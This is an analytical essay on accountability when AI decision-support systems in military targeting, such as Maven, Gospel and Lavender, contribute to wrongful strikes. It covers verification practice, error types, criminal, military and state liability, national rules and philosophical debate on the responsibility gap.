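# Accountability for failures of AI decision-support systems in war: blame, review and error rates

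## How an AI recommendation becomes a military decision, and how it can fail

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a target or a course of action, which a person must approve before anyone acts on it. Armed forces use these systems to find targets, match weapons to them, plan supplies and forecast enemy movements. Simpler computer aids are decades old. Air defence crews, for example, have long used software that follows fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. The newer systems rely on machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to patterns in a large set of examples, and people often struggle to trace how an input led to an output.

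Human approval separates these systems from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the two cause harm differently. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack, whereas the same error by a decision-support system hurts nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. Some equipment can fit either category, however. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator orders each engagement, and an automatic one.

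A person reviews the recommendation before a strike, so a bad outcome always has at least two possible explanations: the recommendation was wrong, or the check on it was poor. Determining which applies, and who should answer for it, requires some knowledge of the systems and the procedure around them.

### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The US system began in 2017 as Project Maven, an attempt to use software to review drone video. Lawfare describes an early demonstration, built by a startup for $120,000, in which a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a specific object came into view. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports that people went through such video by hand before Maven, and that by 2019 US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of footage.

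Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, does much more. It merges satellite images, drone video, infrared readings, location data and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, with yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting GZERO Media (2026) summarises, counts more than 179 data feeds. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the system can also propose which unit should attack, from what direction and with what munition. In late 2024 the Pentagon added a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. It later barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to other companies, including OpenAI. Because the software called "Maven" keeps changing, test results for one year's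 version may be of little use in judging the next.

A senior Pentagon official told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, which is roughly one every four minutes. Neither figure measures how many strikes began with a machine's recommendation. Many users never choose a target, because Maven is also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

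Israel's two best-known systems perform narrower tasks. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) flags buildings and other structures, and Lavender flags people. Most public knowledge of how the Israeli military used them in Gaza after October 2023 comes from +972 Magazine and its partner outlet Local Call, which interviewed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and that at one point it listed as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024) repeated the account but cautioned that the officers were anonymous and that it could not verify what they said.

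The Israel Defense Forces describe a much more modest role for the systems. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and Gospel a tool that points analysts to objects worth researching. It denies that either one selects targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), as relayed by Nadibaidze and colleagues, reconciles the accounts by suggesting that the military may have intended Lavender as a store of intelligence but then used it to validate targets under wartime pressure. If so, settling the argument requires knowing how people used the software's output as well as its intended purpose.

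### From data to strike

Military doctrines divide the work differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The phases overlap and feed back into each other. Militaries already use decision-support systems in the last three.

Suppose an army wants to destroy its enemy's weapons stores in a town. The army's software combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls, phone locations, informants' reports, and databases that analysts compiled years earlier. It then compares each building with examples that people have labelled. One warehouse fits the pattern, with lorries arriving at night and calls from a phone already linked to the enemy. The software flags the warehouse and gives it a confidence score of 87 out of 100.

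That score measures how well the warehouse fits the pattern, but it is easy to misread as the chance that the warehouse holds weapons. A score of 87 means an 87 percent chance only if somebody has checked that about 87 in every 100 similar buildings with that score, in similar conditions, do hold weapons. Somebody must also choose the cut-off above which a building goes on the list. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 makes the list longer, so the system misses fewer real weapons stores (fewer false negatives) but flags more ordinary warehouses (more false positives). Choosing the cut-off is a decision about acceptable risk, and someone has usually made it before the operator starts work.

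The operator, in this case an intelligence analyst, then checks the recommendation. To do this usefully, the analyst needs evidence from outside the feeds behind the flag, since a second copy of the same report confirms nothing. The IDF and the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine describe very different procedures for this human check. The IDF says its rules require an analyst to examine the basis of any Gospel suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target after that. The officers described spending about 20 seconds on each name on Lavender's list, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

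Time is the obvious constraint. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. According to Manson, Maven processed about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. Nobody reports a team of 20 handling 5,000 targets, but as an illustration, 20 people working twelve-hour shifts would have 240 hours between them, or about 14 minutes per target at the lower rate and under 3 minutes at the higher one.

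Lawyers and other specialists come in next. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, to take feasible precautions, and to refrain from a strike whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A confidence score cannot establish that a strike meets these requirements. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records a 2023 panel at which Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross called a system's output a "technical proxy": software may detect the shape of a tank, but whether anyone may lawfully attack it at that moment depends on circumstances, such as the presence of civilians. For the warehouse, staff would estimate who is likely to be inside and nearby, and at what hour.

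The commander's decision is a separate phase of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's joint targeting cycle, after target development and the analysis of available weapons. Approval does not always lead straight to an attack. In the US process that Defense One (2026) outlines, planners turn a database of targets into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into air tasking orders for individual units. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that planning a day's air sorties normally takes 72 hours. A warehouse that held rockets when planning began may be empty, or full of displaced families, by the time of the attack.

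After a strike, the military estimates what it hit and with what effect, a step called battle damage assessment. According to Klare, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. That speed helps only if the reports are right. An assessment that records "warehouse destroyed" confirms that the bomb landed where the crew aimed it, but not that the warehouse ever held weapons.

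### Four outcomes, two of them hard to see

The person can accept or reject the recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong.

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | Correct acceptance: the force strikes a valid target | Mistaken acceptance: the force strikes something it should not have |
| Person rejects | Mistaken rejection: a valid target goes free | Correct rejection: the check prevents a bad strike |

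These labels depend on whether the decision matched the facts, including facts that came out only afterwards. A careful commander with misleading evidence can still make a mistaken acceptance. Civilian deaths do not prove that an acceptance was mistaken, since a lawful strike on a real weapons store may kill people next door. The table also leaves out any weapons store that the software never flagged, because there was no recommendation to accept or reject.

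Mistaken acceptance tends to leave evidence. There is a crater, and there may be bodies, survivors, hospital records, satellite images and news reports. The military will usually have looked at the site to assess the damage. Some mistaken acceptances stay hidden, particularly where outsiders cannot reach the place or the attacker counts every dead man as a fighter, but the physical traces still exist.

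When an operator rejects a recommendation, there is no strike and so no damage to assess. If the operator dismisses the flag on a warehouse that holds rockets, someone could move the rockets and fire them a month later from another town. To connect that attack with the dismissed flag, an investigator would need records of the recommendation and the rejection, and some way of tracing the rockets back to the warehouse. Militaries do not always keep even those records. After the 2021 fighting in Gaza, a review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, found that Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what was not, because the intelligence that analysts had examined and ruled out was gone.

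Correct rejections also leave no visible trace. When an operator stops a strike on a clinic, the clinic carries on as before. A military that studies only its strikes will therefore know something about the recommendations its operators wrongly accepted, but very little about how often they overrule the machine or whether they are right to. Air defence is a partial exception, because a crew that dismisses a correct warning of an incoming missile may find out within seconds.

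### Where a fault can start

Bad data can make a recommendation wrong before any model runs. Databases can become outdated when a building's use changes or a phone passes to someone else. Outdated maps are the leading explanation for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. An enemy may also plant false data.

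Even with perfect data, a model can fail because it learned the wrong pattern in training or because it is used in a setting unlike the one it was built for. The dataset used to train Lavender reportedly included some civil defence workers, whose movements and contacts would then have helped define what the model identified as a militant. Such errors should also be fixable after training, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

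The interface gets less attention than it deserves. At the panel that Woodcock recorded, the human-machine researcher Jurriaan van Diggelen contrasted a display that gives only the most probable answer with one that gives the arguments for and against several options. The second makes it easier for users to question the options, but a long explanation is useless to someone without time to read it. Small design choices also matter, since a yellow box based on a ten-year-old record looks the same as one based on this morning's video unless the designers show the date.

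The operator may skip the check or show automation bias, a tendency, much studied in experiments, to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Even when the recommendation and the check are both sound, the commander can misjudge the likely civilian harm, choose too large a bomb or dismiss an analyst's doubts. This danger long predates machine learning. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a Pentagon manual warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, damage the strategic position of the United States and its allies.

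The institution that fielded the system sets the cut-off score, the number of analysts, their training and the pace of work. It also decides which targets are worth a strike. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* cites sources who said that Israeli officials had significantly lowered the criteria for killing a target at home. Another of the magazine's sources said that superiors judged analysts by how many targets they generated. The IDF says that it assesses every strike individually. If the sources are right, better software would not have fixed the problem, because an accurate system would have carried out the same policy more efficiently.

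Faults also combine. Suppose the warehouse became a clinic two years ago, but nobody updated the database and the display did not show the age of the entry. The analyst had three minutes, and the colonel who approved the strike saw a score of 87 and the analyst's signature. Each person involved can blame someone else with some justification.

### Responsibility, accountability, blame and liability

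Responsibility, accountability, blame and legal liability are different things, though writers on the subject often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is a person's connection to an outcome through their role and the choices they made or failed to make. Accountability is the duty to explain those choices to someone who has the power to question the person and impose consequences. Blame is the judgement that a person did wrong and deserves reproach. Legal liability is exposure under the law to punishment or an order to pay compensation.

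The clinic example shows that responsibility, blame and criminal guilt are distinct. The colonel approved the strike, so she is responsible for it and must account for it to her superiors, even if an inquiry concludes that any competent officer would have done the same. The analyst may deserve some blame for a hurried check without having committed a crime. The official who failed to maintain the database may never come up in the inquiry, though without that neglect the warehouse would not have been on the list.

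## What law and military rules say about who answers

The colonel who approved the strike on the clinic may not have broken the law. That depends much more on how she checked the target and what she could have known at the time than on what the building turned out to be.

### The duty to check and the reasonable commander

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires people who plan or approve an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. "Feasible" means practicable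 given the military and humanitarian circumstances, so a colonel with an hour to spare and a drone overhead must check more than a colonel whose troops are under fire.

The case is harder when a commander is short of time only because her headquarters wants 200 targets by evening. If the warehouse will still be there tomorrow, there is no military reason to finish the check in three minutes, and a lawyer could fairly argue that a more thorough check was feasible.

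Courts and military lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of that information, could have expected excessive civilian harm. The best-known example is the earlier case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered his troops to lay waste to Finnmark, in northern Norway, as they retreated in 1944. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they did not. A US tribunal at Nuremberg saw evidence that the destruction had been unnecessary, but in 1948 it acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have thought otherwise at the time.

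Hindsight is excluded because two commanders who make the same check on the same evidence deserve the same judgement, even if one hits a rocket store and the other a clinic. Punishing the unlucky one would also teach other commanders nothing about what to do before a strike.

However, not knowing something is no excuse if a reasonable check would have revealed it. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), former Pentagon lawyer Gary Corn said that investigators of the Minab school strike would want to know whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. In the clinic case, the answer would depend on the age of the database entry. If the colonel knew that the display left out dates, she should have asked for one. If a dozen earlier strikes had hit buildings whose use had changed years before, she should probably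 have known to ask even if she didn't know this about the display. Past errors therefore raise the standard of care for later users, provided that somebody records them and passes them on.

A commander who mistakenly rejects a correct flag on a rocket store breaks none of the rules on attack in the law of armed conflict, even if the rockets later kill people on her own side. That law allows attacks on military objectives but rarely requires them. Her superiors may still punish her under military law. But a commander who rejects the software's recommendation of restraint, for example by overriding one of Maven's no-strike boxes and bombing a school, would struggle to show that she did everything feasible to verify the target.

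### Ignoring a system with a better record

Could a court fault a commander for ignoring a system that she knew to be more accurate than her own staff? Suppose tests show that the system misjudges 5 buildings in 100 and that analysts misjudge 10. The system flags a warehouse as military, while an analyst working from separate evidence thinks it is civilian. If half the buildings they examine are military and their errors are unrelated, the chance that the system is right is

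(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68.

The analyst is therefore wrong in about two out of three such disagreements. But a commander who bombed a building with a one-in-three chance of being civilian could hardly say that she had verified the target. The law of armed conflict allows her to hold fire, even though the system is right more often than the analyst.

If the system instead marks the building as civilian and the analyst calls it military, the same arithmetic gives a 68 percent chance that the building is civilian. A commander who strikes anyway would have great difficulty defending that decision. She may also be at fault if she never consulted an available system with a proven record of catching such errors. Guided bombs offer a rough parallel. No general rule obliges a state to use them, but a commander who has them available may have to choose them if an unguided bomb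 would foreseeably kill more civilians. Whether a commander overrode the system or never consulted it, its record has to come from conditions like the ones she faced, because accuracy in open desert is weak evidence of accuracy in a crowded town.

### Routes to liability

Bo notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody has yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. (AWS are autonomous weapon systems.) Lawyers therefore have to apply general rules to a situation that no criminal court has considered. These rules differ mainly in what the accused must have known or intended.

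Liability for war crimes is the hardest to establish. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor must generally show that the accused meant to attack civilians, or attacked knowing that civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The colonel meant to bomb the building but believed that it held weapons. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that such a case depends on whether relying on the faulty output was a reasonable mistake of fact. Article 32 of the statute sets a more lenient test. A mistake excludes guilt if it removes the required intent or knowledge, so even a careless mistake is a defence if the court accepts that it was honest.

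That rule is harder to apply to bulk decisions. Suppose a commander knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong and approves 1,000 of them without checking any. She does not know that any particular target is civilian, but she can be practically certain that dozens are. The Rome Statute defines knowledge of a consequence as awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Whether certainty about a total meets that definition is an open question. The case would have been easier for the Yugoslav tribunal, which held in Galić that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

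Command responsibility has a lower threshold. A military superior is criminally liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy describe this as a negligence standard and point out that it requires superiors to seek out information rather than blindly trust assurances from subordinates. But the doctrine applies only if subordinates committed a crime. If the analyst and the colonel both made honest mistakes, neither committed a war crime, and the general above them is not liable under this doctrine, however badly he supervised them.

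Ordinary carelessness can be an offence under military law. In the United States, Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction, which means failing, deliberately or through neglect, to perform a duty that the person knew or should have known about. An analyst who skips a mandatory check can be guilty without intending to harm civilians, but one who checks carefully and makes a mistake, or who lacks the ability to do the task, is not. The US court-martial manual gives the example of a recruit who tries earnestly at rifle training but fails to qualify.

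The prosecutor also has to identify the duty, which can come from regulations, orders or standard procedures. The 2016 Pentagon manual that Aftergood publicised could therefore matter in such a case. The charge is weak without a rule on what the check must include.

Military law is also the main way to hold people liable for mistakenly rejecting a system's warning. Article 99 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, on misbehaviour before the enemy, covers those who endanger their unit through neglect or wilfully fail to do their utmost against an enemy they have a duty to engage. An air defence officer who missed a correct warning because he was not paying attention could face such a charge, but an officer who studied the warning and took it for a false alarm probably could not.

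Administrative sanctions do not require a criminal state of mind. A superior who has lost confidence in an officer can reprimand her or remove her from command, so only these sanctions can end a career over an honest and careful mistake. Whether they do depends heavily on the superior. After a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. It punished nobody for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

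A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. Small faults by several people, such as the stale database, the missing date and the three-minute check, can together amount to a breach because the same state is responsible for all of them. Blaming the software does not remove that responsibility. The state owes compensation only if there is a breach, however, and many lawyers would find none if the commander took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. Any payment to the families would then be voluntary. Victims also need a court with jurisdiction, which they often lack. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, concludes that command responsibility and state responsibility are together enough to maintain accountability. That conclusion is less convincing as an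 account of how often the rules are enforced than as a description of the rules themselves.

Developers are further from the strike and harder to hold liable. Under the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime must generally act for the purpose of facilitating it, and a programmer who leaves a bug in the code has no such purpose. Civil suits require less proof of intent but face other obstacles, at least in the United States. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter copilot who died after he could not open an escape hatch. The Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed known dangers that the government was unaware of. Lawyers could argue over what counts as a precise specification for a model that learned its behaviour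 from data. Claims arising from combat face a further barrier. In 1992 a US appeals court rejected claims by families of passengers on an Iranian airliner that the warship *Vincennes* had shot down, including claims against makers of the ship's air defence system.

### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

A careful commander who makes an honest mistake commits no crime, with or without AI. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller thinks this weakens the common complaint that AI creates a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a death. His *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) concerns autonomous weapons, but much of the argument also applies to decision-support systems. A soldier is not a war criminal if he fires on a vehicle he sincerely believes is an enemy tank, or if his normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions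 and kills civilians. Heller reasons that because the law already leaves such deaths unpunished, machine errors are a special problem only if they widen the gap, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

Bo agrees that the gap exists but rejects the comparison between machine and human error. Armed forces mostly use AI in combination with people, so errors are seldom purely one or the other. People choose and label the training data, the software's output influences what the analyst pays attention to, and earlier faults may have made the analyst's own error inevitable. Bo also doubts that anyone has adequate figures on how often people misidentify targets without AI.

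Bo also objects that the existing gap is partly a choice. She attributes it to laws aimed at intended harm, a lack of political will, and a belief that some mistakes are unavoidable. She draws on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan to describe a targeting process in which the officer who estimates casualties can feel that the commander forced the figure on him, while the commander can believe that she acted on good information. When civilians die, everyone involved can blame someone else. AI adds more people to this process. Bo also worries about misplaced blame, and cites research on how control of aircraft shifted to automation while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

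Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that refusing to compare people with machines could mean rejecting a weapon that would kill fewer civilians. He argues that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must prove that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in that kind of combat. For the missing figures on human performance, he points to psychological research on decisions under stress, misidentification statistics from Afghanistan and Iraq, and data on how accurately soldiers shoot.

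The shooting data are of little use here because a decision-support system recommends targets but doesn't strike them. The misidentification figures are more relevant. Bo's point about mixed teams is stronger for decision-support systems than for the autonomous weapons Heller had in mind, since a person is always part of the process. But it is a reason to change the comparison rather than abandon it, and a military can do this by testing analysts who have the software against analysts who do not.

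The number of strikes matters as well as the error rate. If analysts alone approve 100 strikes and 10 percent are mistaken, there are 10 mistaken strikes. If analysts with software approve 1,000 and 5 percent are mistaken, there are 50. Heller's test leaves unclear whether the gap has shrunk or grown, because the error rate has halved but the number of mistaken strikes that may go unpunished has risen fivefold.

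### Scharf and Bazzy's proposal

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to close the gap by adapting existing doctrines. They reject strict liability, under which a court could convict someone without proof of any guilty state of mind. They argue that it would drop the requirement of fault for very serious crimes, and that it would need a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute at a time when states are reluctant to accept new limits. They also cite a fear among experts that reopening the Geneva Conventions would weaken them.

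Scharf and Bazzy would adapt command responsibility so that courts treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate". The commander would have to ensure that it was properly designed and tested, monitor it, and intervene when it went wrong, much as she would with a human subordinate. Any punishment would fall on people, since software cannot be blameworthy. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders, because whoever sets the thresholds and picks the training data influences which targets the system suggests.

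Scharf and Bazzy would adapt accessory liability by treating the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who knowingly contribute to its use as accessories. They cite as precedent the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga had helped supply the weapons, and the judges convicted him as an accessory because he knew what the attackers intended. By analogy, they argue that an officer who fields a system despite known and serious risks could be an accessory to the resulting war crime without intending any particular death.

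The analogy is flawed because the fighters at Bogoro meant to kill civilians, while software has no intent, as Scharf and Bazzy accept. The analyst who trusted the software made a mistake, so there is still no guilty perpetrator for anyone to assist. Command responsibility has the same problem if the software is treated as a subordinate. Alessandra Spadaro states this objection in the title of a 2023 article that Bo cites, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. The doctrine is also hard to apply to developers, because a programmer who cannot give orders to soldiers or punish them lacks the effective control it requires.

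The ICC would also find it hard to adopt the proposal by interpretation alone. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to read the definitions of crimes strictly and forbids them to extend those definitions by analogy. Scharf and Bazzy rely on the idea that knowingly running a risk can count as intent, but ICC judges rejected that reading of the statute's general rule in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. Accessory liability also might not remove the incentive to stay ignorant of a system's flaws, as they hope it would, because a rule that depends on knowledge gives people a reason to avoid learning too much. At one point Scharf and Bazzy extend liability to people who "should have known", but Katanga's conviction rested on what he actually knew.

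Their proposal is more persuasive for a commander who keeps using a system after repeated reports that it flags clinics as targets. She could hardly call the next such error an honest mistake, though existing law might already cover her conduct. A national parliament could address ordinary carelessness more directly by making it a crime to approve a strike with gross negligence.

### National and alliance rules

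Military rules could help establish who is responsible without creating a new crime. If they specified what an operator had to check, an investigator could establish whether the operator had done so. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares the main national and alliance rules, and West examines the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

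| Rule | What it covers | Main wording on people | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (reissued 2023) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binding within the Pentagon |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | AI across defence | "appropriate human oversight" | Ministry of Defence policy |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | AI in defence | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Agreed principles |
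| Australian policy (March 2026) | AI across defence | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | Departmental policy |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Military AI | "appropriate care" | Non-binding; 54 states by September 2024 |

The rules in this table depend heavily on the word "appropriate". In a 2018 paper that West quotes, the United States defended the vagueness, arguing that the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. It also distinguished judgement from control, since an operator with complete control of a weapon can still use it badly. Both points are sound, but so vague a standard gives a prosecutor little help in a dereliction case, because an analyst who spent 20 seconds on a target can say that 20 seconds was appropriate.

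West notes that "appropriate care" is not a legal term, but takes it to mean a conscious decision about a particular use of the system, informed by the system's function, the user's training, the target and its surroundings, and the law. The declaration's neighbouring commitments are more concrete. States should make sure that their own personnel can audit how a military AI system was built, and that anyone who uses it or approves its use understands its limits and has training to reduce automation bias. If a state endorsed those commitments but did not give its analysts that training, an inquiry would have good reason to examine the responsibility of their superiors.

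The US directive is also limited because it governs weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's three levels of autonomy: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and autonomous. Targeting software that only makes recommendations does not fit easily into any of them. Officials still cite the directive when reporters ask about AI in general. Lyngaas and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* both quote a Defense Department official who said that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop. But the directive requires "appropriate" judgement rather than a human in the loop, and it provides for weapons that select targets themselves. The official also said that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within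 the software itself". That keeps a person answerable for every strike, but it does not divide responsibility between the analyst, the colonel and the officials who chose the system.

When allies share a system, a commander may also have to ask whose standard applies. The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a recommendation from a partner country's model with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 seconds for the legal officer to give advice. Australia has promised in its policy to review new weapons legally, but the policy sets no procedure for a commander in this position. According to The Cove, Australian commanders in practice follow whichever standard the partner built into the tool, while remaining answerable under Australian law.

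The Cove proposes a short script for the legal officer, whose first question is whether the evidence shows a lawful target independently of the AI. Requiring this question would help in court as well as in the operations room, because an investigator could find out whether anyone had asked it and what the answer was.

### The revised US targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. Bloomberg, which saw internal documents, reported that the new version opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

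The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announces that the service has revised its own targeting publication to incorporate updates from Joint Publication 3-60, the joint doctrine on targeting. The revision changes 50 definitions, adds requirements on preventing and responding to civilian harm, and includes recent changes to dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear too late for normal planning. The newsletter does not identify the edition of the joint publication, so some or all of these changes may predate April.

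Doctrine cannot cancel the legal duty to take feasible precautions, but it influences what officers regard as normal, and so what a reasonable commander would do. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection could weaken as armed forces accept limited human judgement and replace it with probability scores. It recommends that states set out in their doctrine how they will prevent this. Until the Pentagon releases the new US text, outsiders cannot tell what it counts as verification. If it lets an operator treat the software's output as verification, a hasty approval that once looked like neglect could pass as compliance. If it requires an independent check, investigators would have a specific duty to judge conduct against, which the published rules lack.

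## Philosophical arguments about blaming the person who decided

A clear rule on verification would help an investigator determine whether the colonel did her job, but it would not settle whether she deserves blame for an error she had little chance of catching. Philosophers took up that question well before armies began using machine learning to find targets. Most of them were writing about autonomous weapons, but their arguments about what a person must know and control before anyone can fairly blame her matter just as much when she approves a machine's recommendation.

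### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He assumes, as most people would, that a person is responsible for an act only if she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives to choose from. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual largely determines who meets that condition. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she accepts responsibility for the results when she switches it on. If the machine does something that contradicts the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.

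Machines that keep learning while in use do not fit this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Nobody in the building told it to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the software had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap because nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible. He accepts that accidents without a culprit are nothing new and that society already shares their cost through taxes and insurance, but he worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

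*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the idea to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who should stand trial. The programmers could not predict what a learning machine would choose, and if they warned the buyers that it might attack the wrong people, the buyers took on that risk. The officer who sent the aircraft did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions that their commanders do not fully control but who are too young to be held responsible for them.

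Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, since the dead and their families are owed at least that much respect. He makes an exception for accidents, but concludes that using a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible would be unethical.

Requiring human approval seems to solve the problem of having no one to blame, because the approver can refuse and a court can punish her if she approves for bad reasons. Sparrow agrees that it avoids the problem "in the short-to-medium term", but he doubts this will last, because faster fighting will put pressure on militaries to remove the approver. He also thinks a version of the problem remains while she is still there. In his example, a fighter pilot's display uses AI to turn radar returns into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot is free to hold fire but does not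 know he has any reason to.

Matthias raises a different objection in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer. An expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program was built for places that have no expert. If every machine could have an expert beside it, he writes, nobody would need the machine. This is too strong for targeting, because finding a target usually takes much longer than checking it. An analyst might need ten minutes to check a warehouse that would have taken her a month to find. But the objection applies if her headquarters gives her only 20 seconds to check it. Human approval closes the responsibility gap only if the approver has the time and the means to learn something about the target beyond what the software provides.

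### Simpson's argument for excusing the commander

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that even a commander with plenty of time may have no good way to judge a machine's advice. He mainly discusses recommended courses of action, such as where to send a tank company, rather than individual targets.

Simpson's first premise is that the best advice may look wrong to experts. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game baffled the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, and Fan Hui, the European champion, who was judging the match, said he first thought it was a bad move. The move proved decisive, and AlphaGo won the match four games to one. Simpson calls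 this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and sees signs of it in military software. An AI pilot won a series of simulated dogfights 5–0, often choosing head-on gun attacks, which are so dangerous for human pilots that the rules forbid them in training.

Simpson expects software in a headquarters to produce similar surprises. It might recommend sending a tank into a town where standard tactics call for infantry. There could be a good reason, such as that no enemy infantry are nearby and a bridge must be taken quickly, but the commander may never learn what it is.

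The second premise is that the commander cannot use her own expertise to assess such a plan, because the plan conflicts with the principles she would use to assess it. She can judge it only by how reliable the system's recommendations are in general. The third premise is that establishing this reliability is mainly the job of the people who developed the system, bought it and approved it for operations.

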